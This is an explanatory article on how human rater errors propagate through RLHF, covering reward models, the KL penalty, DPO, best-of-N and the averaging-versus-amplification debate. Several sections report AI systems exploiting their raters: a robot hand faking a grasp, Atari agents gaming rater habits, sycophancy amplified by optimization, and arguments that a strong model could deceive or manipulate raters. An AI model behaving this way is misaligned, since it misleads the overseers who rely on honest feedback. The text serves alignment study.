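# How errors by human raters affect reinforcement learning from human feedback

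## How a model learns from human comparisons, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on judgments of its outputs by people called raters. Raters usually compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use the method for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as the usefulness of a summary or the tone of a reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced its modern form, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the language model GPT-3. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another stage uses problems whose answers a program can check, while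 RLHF handles much of what no program can check, especially style and subtle preferences.

Raters misread, get tired and are misled by good prose. Training uses their choices as the signal of quality, so it matters how their mistakes affect what the model learns.

### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from a language model that can already answer requests. The technical literature calls such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and the model before any feedback is the base policy. For a prompt such as "Why is the sky blue?" the base policy could produce many answers. The developer draws two of them, A and B, and a rater marks one as better. Ouyang and colleagues instead had raters rank four to nine outputs at a time, which yields up to 36 pairs per ranking. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human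 Preferences*, asked raters for the best of four because they had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

Human raters are far too slow to guide the training directly. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled outputs but had at most about 60,000 human judgments per task. The developer therefore fits a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Training then uses these scores in place of human judgments.

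What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. It takes the chance that a rater prefers A to B to depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

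Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time. Now a real choice arrives. The training measures its surprise with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

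If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, and each vote's effect on the gap between them is proportional to the probability the model gave the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a vote for B, which narrows it. One unexpected label therefore has almost three times the effect of an expected one. Over many votes, the effects cancel when 73% of the votes go to A, and the gap stays at 1.

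The learned scores reflect how often raters choose an output, whether or not the raters are right. The loss does not distinguish a considered minority opinion from an accidental click.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for rater error mainly when two outputs are nearly equal, where it treats the choice as close to a coin toss. When one output is far better, it assumes that raters will almost always choose it. People also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues added to their model a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

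### From scores to a policy

In the last step the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Left unchecked, this goes wrong in a way that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe: language models often end up producing nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it started. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

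KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ the base policy. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it grows as π favours outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. The full objective is to choose the policy that maximizes

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the base policy to raise its score. The penalty also helps keep the reward model accurate, because the reward model has learned only from outputs like those the base policy tends to produce.

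*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates the known result that the optimal policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the base policy produces each of the two earlier outputs half the time, then with β = 1 the optimal policy produces A 73% of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred it. With β = 0.2, it produces A 99.3% of the time.

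The raters split 73 to 27 in favour of A, but the policy now chooses A almost every time. The minority's preference has almost disappeared from the model's behaviour, which removes the errors if A is the better answer but removes the correct judgements if the majority was wrong.

### DPO and best-of-N

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It inverts the one-line solution above to find the scores for which a given policy would be optimal. The score of an output is β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger the more the policy's implied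 scores disagree with the label. This helps when the policy is wrong, but it also gives more weight to a mistaken label when the policy is right, as happens when training a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods can still optimize a flawed signal too far, even without a separate reward model.

In best-of-N, the developer draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. The result behaves like a new policy, and a larger N takes it further from the base policy. Researchers had long put the KL divergence between the two at log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats (natural-log units) for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024)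 proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, however large N is. The paper also showed that the reward model scores the chosen output above a fresh draw from the base policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is at most 80% for N = 4. Researchers like to use best-of-N in experiments because they can control how hard they select by changing N.

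### Three places where errors enter

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise, and the same division works for errors.

Errors first enter through the rater's judgment. Raters have limited time, and many earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. Sometimes they also can't see the information they need to judge an output. Casper and colleagues give an example in which collecting more labels would not correct the resulting error. Outputs of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Outputs of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, even though B is worth more.

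A second source of error is the reward model's fit to finite data. Many different scoring rules agree with the same set of comparisons, and training may find one that relies on the wrong feature even when every label is correct. If confident answers in the data also tend to be correct, a reward model can learn to score answers by their confidence. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their own raters' choices 72.4% of the time and unfamiliar raters' choices 69.6% of the time. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

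As training raises the reward model's score, it shifts the policy towards outputs unlike those the raters compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Casper and colleagues observe that the region where the reward model is inaccurate is "precisely where the policy will learn to go". The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues tried this on a summarization task, and raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on the original comparisons. On simpler tasks, where the aim was a cheerful or descriptive style, fresh comparisons made no difference.

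Overoptimization is the point at which raising the reward model's score further lowers the true quality of the outputs. To observe it, researchers need a measure of true quality, which raters cannot provide if the study is about their errors. Gao and colleagues instead used the score from a large reward model, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of outputs, then tracked the gold reward while optimizing the smaller models' scores.

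Random noise alone can explain part of what Gao and colleagues saw. Suppose the score is the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and for lucky error, so only half the apparent gain is real. But the real gain never turns negative in this simple case. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or some other mechanism was also at work.

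Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule under which the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would allow roughly 2.3 more nats.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

What happens to an error in training depends heavily on its kind, and a teacher marking essays can illustrate the kinds that matter here.

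The teacher occasionally enters a mark on the wrong line of the register. This is a random error, meaning that, given which essay is better, the chance of a mistake does not depend on what the essays contain. In comparison data, the simplest random error is a label that flips with a fixed probability. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the recorded preference is the reverse of the correct one.

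A systematic error depends on some feature of the case being judged. If a teacher always marks work in alphabetical order and gets harsher towards midnight, a pupil called Young loses marks every time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists systematic errors that human raters make, including a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent but wrong ones.

An exploitable error is a systematic error that rewards bad outputs the policy can produce. If a teacher's marks depend on where a pupil's surname falls in the alphabet, pupils cannot exploit the error by changing their work. But if the teacher also gives credit for every footnote without checking any, pupils soon find that they can invent footnotes. Casper and colleagues describe a case from robotics in which raters watched two-dimensional video of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand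 learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same as grasping from that angle.

Whether a rater's weakness can be exploited depends on both the rater and the policy. If a rater tends to be fooled by well-made fake citations, this does no harm until the model can write them, and a strong KL penalty may delay that.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers on which raters disagreed and traced most of the disagreements to taste or unclear requests. For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. It is hard to see how preferring either answer would be an error. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025)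 use "error" only for labels with invalid causes, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and call the rest "human label variation".

Standard training does not distinguish raters' mistakes from differences of opinion. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one output about as firmly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed. Some newer methods do make the distinction. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, describes filtering out logically inconsistent labels while modelling differences of opinion as a spread of scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer a question without holding any view on it, and such a label is neither a mistaken preference nor a dissenting one.

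A flip rate is meaningful only when one output is better than the other. When the choice is a matter of taste, the concern is whose preference the model learns, which is a separate problem from rater error.

### Better or worse than the labels

When questions have a right answer, we can check whether the trained policy is better or worse than the labels it learned from. For example, raters might choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one in 30% of comparisons. Training has corrected this error if the policy then gives confident wrong answers to 5% of such questions, and amplified it if the policy gives them to 60%. A fair test also needs the base policy's rate, because training has corrected nothing if the model rarely made the mistake before. It also helps to train a second copy on clean labels for comparison.

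Someone or something other than the original raters has to evaluate the trained policy. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because a policy that has learned to exploit their habits will look excellent to them. Average accuracy can also mislead, because a policy may be more accurate than its labels overall and still show one particular fault far more often than the base policy did.

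One view is that raters' errors average out over many comparisons, so the policy ends up better than the labels it was trained on. Another is that training magnifies the errors, because it optimizes the policy toward whatever raters overrate. A third is that the outcome depends on the training method, and that better methods can correct the errors.

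## The view that rater errors average out

If raters pick the better output four times out of five and make random errors the rest of the time, a model trained on their choices can learn to prefer the better output almost always. The view that errors average out rests on this simple arithmetic and on experiments in which a model trained on human labels did nearly as well as one trained on error-free labels.

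### What random flips do to comparisons

Consider two outputs, A and B, and suppose that a rater who never slipped would prefer A with probability p. Each choice then flips with probability e on its way into the data, perhaps because the rater clicked the wrong button. A can become the recorded winner in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and the label did not flip, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the rater preferred B and the label did flip, which has probability e(1 − p). The sum is

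recorded share for A = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons instead of 90%. The flips pull A's share towards one half, but A still wins more often than B at any flip rate below 50%. The labels carry no information at exactly 50%, and the worse output wins more often above that.

The flips do increase the number of comparisons needed. They multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, which in this example reduces it from 40 percentage points to 24. Chance variation in A's share falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting the smaller lead as reliably takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

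Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no rules. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from records of past searches, some of which missed the contraband. The official has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest records. The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong records, which are a share e of the total. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees at the rate e + d(1 − 2e), which is higher than e whenever e is below one half. With enough records, the official can detect this difference, and needs to know only that e is below one half, not its exact value. The proof concerns how much data is enough, and finding the best rule can still take an impractical amount of computation.

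Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, did the same for the Bradley–Terry model. They studied a scheme that flips some labels on purpose, so that nobody can tell from the data what a particular rater chose. For simple reward models, the error in the estimated scores grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e), so the number of comparisons needed to offset it again grows by the square of that factor. They proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

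Their analysis also shows that an ordinary fit to flipped labels shrinks the gaps between scores. At a flip rate of 20%, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.57, and a true gap of 5 as 1.4. The better output still scores higher, but under the same KL penalty the policy will move less towards it. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss for it, as Chowdhury and colleagues do. One who doesn't can lower β, which partly offsets the shrinkage.

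The arithmetic assumes that flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, so a low average error rate is not enough. Suppose raters err on 10% of comparisons for most prompts, but on 70% for the tenth of prompts that touch on a popular misconception. The average error rate is only 16%, yet on those prompts most comparisons favor the wrong answer, and collecting more of them only makes that result more certain. Deliberate errors are worse still. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no method can reliably learn a rule that is 95% accurate if an adversary controls 5% of the examples. The formula also treats every mistake as a complete reversal, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that when raters grade how much better one output is, their mistakes can vary in size.

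### How a model can beat the people it learned from

If eleven independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 98.8% of the time. But developers rarely pay for eleven votes per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money. Errors then have to average out across different comparisons. If a rater wrongly marks down one accurate summary, correct labels on similar summaries can outweigh the mistake, as long as the reward model learns what the summaries have in common instead of memorizing each label. Policy training then turns a moderate preference into a nearly certain choice, as in the earlier example, where a 73% preference became 99.3%.

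A chess experiment clearly shows errors averaging out, although it involved imitation and no raters. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only players below a certain strength. Two models, trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300, both played at about 1500. They did so only when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. When they instead chose each move as often as the players would have, the advantage disappeared, and the paper proves that in an idealized setting a model that copies its sources this way can never beat the best of them. Weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder in different ways, so the most common move is usually not a blunder.

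A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The stronger players' moves varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player with added noise, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with added noise. Taking the most common move removes scattered blunders but can't supply a good move that hardly any of the players would have found.

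In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a much higher error rate. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on statements by 100 simulated experts about an invented world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and randomly wrong about the rest, yet the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The errors did little harm because they were spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was still the most common. Errors this frequent would ruin data from comparisons of two outputs, because each comparison has only one wrong answer and the errors would all favor that answer. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

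Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, studied a setting closer to RLHF. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters who compared clips of walking and running robots, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, roughly the range an earlier study had found in people. Every rater labelled every pair, and the method estimated each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement and weighted the votes accordingly. In most cases, agents trained on the weighted votes did better than agents trained on any single rater's labels. The simulation assumed that raters made errors independently and that most of the crowd wanted the same behaviour.

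### Human raters against error-free labels

Christiano and colleagues ran the comparison with real people. Atari games and simulated robots have a programmed score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. In some runs, contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. In others, a program always chose the clip with the higher score, which gave error-free "synthetic" labels.

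The researchers took several precautions against mistakes. Contractors could answer that they couldn't tell, and those pairs dropped out of the data. For Atari, the instructions told them to play the game for five minutes before judging anyone else's play. The 10% chance of a random answer that they assumed in the reward model was another precaution. Since half of all random answers are right by luck, it amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up that made the same assumption, write it as

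adjusted probability = 0.9 × P + 0.05

where P is the Bradley–Terry prediction. This is the flip formula with e = 0.05. It matters most on easy pairs. Without the adjustment, one wrong click on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10, and training would distort the scores to accommodate it. With the adjustment, no single label can produce a loss above 3.

Christiano and colleagues also averaged the scores of an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. Each resample leaves out any given comparison about 37% of the time, so a wrong label will usually be missing from at least one model's training data. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs raters should see next, picking those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

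On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough for substantial learning. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There they did clearly better, apparently because raters were instructed to favour a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

The Atari runs used 5,500 human labels. On most games, agents trained on these labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. If random flips were the only difference, the formula for how many extra labels they require would put the flip rate at about 11% for these games, and at about 15% for the robot task where human labels were half as efficient. These rates are plausible, but the human labels differed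 in other ways too. Besides plain mistakes, Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors may have been inconsistent with one another, and that they worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training.

The human results also come from a single run per task, while the synthetic ones average three runs on Atari and five on the robots, so small differences between the two could be luck. The difference was large on the Atari game Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to watch. If raters were close to guessing, the flip rate would have been near one half, and even a large number of extra labels would have added little.

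Ibarz and colleagues measured their raters' mistakes directly and found errors in 5% to 10% of comparisons. To test the effect of such errors, they added mistakes to synthetic labels at various rates. Error rates in the human range did little harm in most games, as the averaging view predicts. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare, where they seriously hurt performance.

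Some of their raters' departures from the game score were consistent. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. More labels from the same raters would only have reinforced these behaviors. But consistent departures from the score can also help. In earlier experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters of the driving game Enduro rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the true score.

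A reward model can fail even when every label is right, so averaging out rater errors is not always enough. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, they got what they call "bizarre behavior". In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. These runs used synthetic labels, so rater error cannot be the cause. The reward model had learned only part of the true score from the early clips, and the agent maximized that part. Ibarz and colleagues likewise found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When labels kept arriving, raters could mark down a bad habit as soon as it became common, provided they recognized it as bad.

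### Raters who supplied no training data

Language models have no programmed score to check against, so the evidence about them comes from people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model. Reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts produced the final model, InstructGPT.

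Raters preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and lacked InstructGPT's additional training. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Part of this improvement came from imitating the contractors' written answers. But raters also chose InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model trained on those answers alone, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added. The training produced outputs that raters liked much better, despite any mistakes the raters had made.

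To test whether the policy had only learned its own raters' habits, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data. These raters came from the same companies but had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The small drop suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the raters.

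It is less clear that the reward models were more accurate than the raters. They agreed with a rater about as often as two raters agreed with each other, 73% of the time, so by this measure a reward model did no better than another rater would have. If all the disagreement came from independent random errors, each rater would be wrong about 16% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match about 84% of their labels, well above what the actual reward models achieved. But some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste, so it is hard to say how often a perfect reward model would match the raters.

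### Errors that raters share

The main objection to this evidence is that the people who judged InstructGPT were much like the people who trained it. A second group of raters can reveal errors peculiar to the first, but not errors that both groups make. If everyone overrates confident answers, both groups will prefer a policy that has learned to sound confident. The reward model's accuracy in predicting new raters' choices has the same weakness, because learning a shared error makes those predictions more accurate.

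Shared errors also limit what larger numbers of raters can achieve. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters provide only as much averaging as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the problem in panels of language models that stand in for human raters, with the result that its title gives.

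Ouyang and colleagues describe a likely example of shared rater error in their own model, InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. New raters with the same instructions would probably reward it too. The researchers also acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI.

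Other experiments support the objection. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences, and the resulting unstable labels caused no visible change in a reward model's standard measures. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured raters' approval separately from the correctness of the outputs, so differences between the two are visible.

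Some of the evidence that rater errors average out does not depend on raters' approval. In the Atari and robot experiments, the final measure was the programmed score, which no rater could influence, and agents trained on human labels still scored close to those trained on error-free labels on most tasks. This is strong evidence for tasks of that kind, but the raters were judging visible events by simple criteria, such as whether a ship got shot. It is much harder to judge whether a paragraph about medicine is true.

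For language, the best reply comes from tests of fact. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. People judged these outputs too, but they could check them against a reference answer or source text, so a shared bias was less likely to affect the results. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. GPT-3 also had not been trained on the contractors' written answers, so some of InstructGPT's improvement in truthfulness may come from those answers and not from the raters' comparisons.

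## The view that training magnifies rater errors

Random rater errors average out, but if raters keep making the same mistake in the same circumstances, a reward model can learn it. The policy then earns higher scores for outputs that cause the mistake. People who think training magnifies rater errors expect this to happen in ordinary training, and to get worse as models get better at producing outputs that raters overrate.

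### Mistakes that a good predictor learns

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument in 2022, as item 20 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that human errors are regular enough to describe briefly and to predict, so the best predictor of raters' answers also predicts their mistakes and gives high scores to outputs that raters would wrongly approve. A policy that perfectly maximizes those scores will produce such outputs. Yudkowsky concludes that this is lethal if the system is powerful enough, because it can get the highest scores by deceiving or manipulating the raters.

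The first half of the argument follows from the loss that developers use to train reward models. Suppose that in half of the comparisons the two answers sound equally confident, and raters choose the correct one 90% of the time. In the other half the wrong answer sounds more confident, and raters choose the correct one only 40% of the time. A reward model whose scores depend only on correctness does best by predicting a 65% chance that raters choose the correct answer in every comparison, for an average loss of about 0.65. One whose scores also depend on confidence can match both rates, which lowers the loss to 0.50. Training therefore favours the second model, even though it scores a confident wrong answer above a less confident correct one. Random rater errors don't allow a similar reduction, because nothing in the answers predicts them.

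Yudkowsky also argues that training corrects a model's false beliefs more reliably than its flawed goals. A false belief leads to predictions that fail, and training on those failures corrects it. But if a model has learned to produce what raters mistakenly approve, the raters keep approving it, so training doesn't correct the error. He therefore expects a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

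To conclude from the loss function that rater errors would be lethal, one must also assume that the reward model has learned raters' judgments perfectly and that the policy maximizes the score without limit. In practice, reward models are approximate, and developers stop training early. The argument gives a reason to expect errors to grow, but no estimate of how much they grow in a given training run.

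In 2015 Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced modern RLHF, distinguished two things a system could learn from videos that people have labelled. It could learn to predict which label a person would give, or to recognize what is in the video roughly as a person does. The two kinds of system give the same labels on ordinary videos, but differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. If people would take the money, the predictor labels the video "apple", while the recognizer labels it as text. Anyone who used the predictor to search for the most apple-like video possible might get one that offers a bribe.

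Researchers can't tell from ordinary labels which of the two systems training has produced. Christiano thought the outcome depended on the kind of simplicity that training favours. A search for the shortest program would tend to find the predictor, and a search for the smallest circuit the recognizer. But if the labels already contain systematic mistakes, the predictor fits them better, as the example about confidence showed.

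### A hand in front of the camera

In the standard example of an exploited rater, the robot hand described earlier moved between the camera and the object and so appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, gives the first-hand account.

The policy could have learned to do this without any notion of a camera or a rater. The policies in this work began with random movements. If a few of those movements happened to bring the hand into the line of sight, raters would have preferred those clips, and the reward model would have learned to score them highly. Training could then have turned a movement that raters misjudged in a few clips into the robot's usual behaviour. Extra raters would not have helped much, since they would have watched the same two-dimensional video.

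OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. The training method worked well when raters could see what they needed to. The same announcement describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognize on video. The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour.

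### How optimization turns a slight preference into a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much training magnifies one error, sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. The correct answer is no, so a policy can either agree with the user or correct them.

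The analysis starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, in which each output's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)), where k = 1/β

The number k measures the pressure that optimization puts on the policy. (The paper calls this quantity β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty, the reverse of the notation used so far.)

Suppose that all flattering answers share one score and all honest answers share another. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(k × gap), where the gap is the flattering score minus the honest score. If raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, the gap under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the base policy flatters 30% of the time, its odds of flattering are 0.43. At a pressure of k = 5, training multiplies those odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. The trained policy then flatters about 76% of the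 time, far above the base policy's 30% and also above the 60% rate at which raters chose flattery.

The same calculation works when the majority is right. The table gives the share of flattering answers at different pressures, both when raters choose flattery 60% of the time and when they choose honesty 60% of the time.

| Pressure | Raters favour flattery 60–40 | Raters favour honesty 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
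| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Optimization magnifies the majority's preference, whatever it is. The averaging view and the magnifying view therefore rely on the same arithmetic. They differ on how often most raters are wrong about something the policy can produce.

In practice, flattering answers differ among themselves in quality and so in score. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this case:

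change in the rate of flattery = Cov(g, exp(k × r)) / Z

Here g is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, Cov is the covariance over the base policy's outputs, and Z is the average of exp(k × r) over those outputs. Flattery becomes more common exactly when it goes together with high values of exp(k × r). Because g takes only two values, the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

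where p is the base policy's rate of flattery, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(k × r) over flattering and honest answers. In the example, this gives 0.21 × (7.59 − 1)/2.98 = 0.46, which takes the rate from 30% to 76%.

Under weak pressure, the condition simplifies to the mean-gap condition, in which flattery increases if flattering answers have a higher average score than honest ones. This is because exp(k × r) is close to 1 + k × r for small k.

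Under strong pressure, average scores no longer reliably predict which kind of answer will become more common, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose that every honest answer scores 1, while one in a hundred misleading answers is persuasive enough to score 3 and the rest score 0. Honest answers score far better on average, and a pressure of 1 cuts misleading answers from 30% to 16%. But a pressure of 3 raises them to 64%, and almost all of these are persuasive. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite reversal, in which rare, very high-scoring good answers prevail under strong pressure. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore wrongly expect training to reduce bad answers or to increase them.

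Best-of-N sampling similarly multiplies the probability of each output by N × Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. With N = 16, an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and one at the 99th percentile becomes almost 14 times more likely. If misleading answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring outputs, best-of-N will select them.

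### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Optimization can only magnify a score gap that already exists, so the next step is to trace the gap back to the raters. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Only these comparisons can raise the scores of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones. The paper summarizes the raters' bias on them as

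B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

where P is the rate at which raters choose the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, B equals the gap between the average scores. A positive B then means that weak optimization increases sycophancy.

B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons, because log(P / (1 − P)) falls without limit as P approaches zero. A few lopsided losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins. For example, suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is −0.09, so very weak optimization makes agreement slightly less common.

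That exception offers little protection in practice. If the base policy in this example agrees with the user 30% of the time, a pressure of 1 already raises the rate to 37%. Training removes the absurd answers and keeps the plausible ones, which are more likely to mislead.

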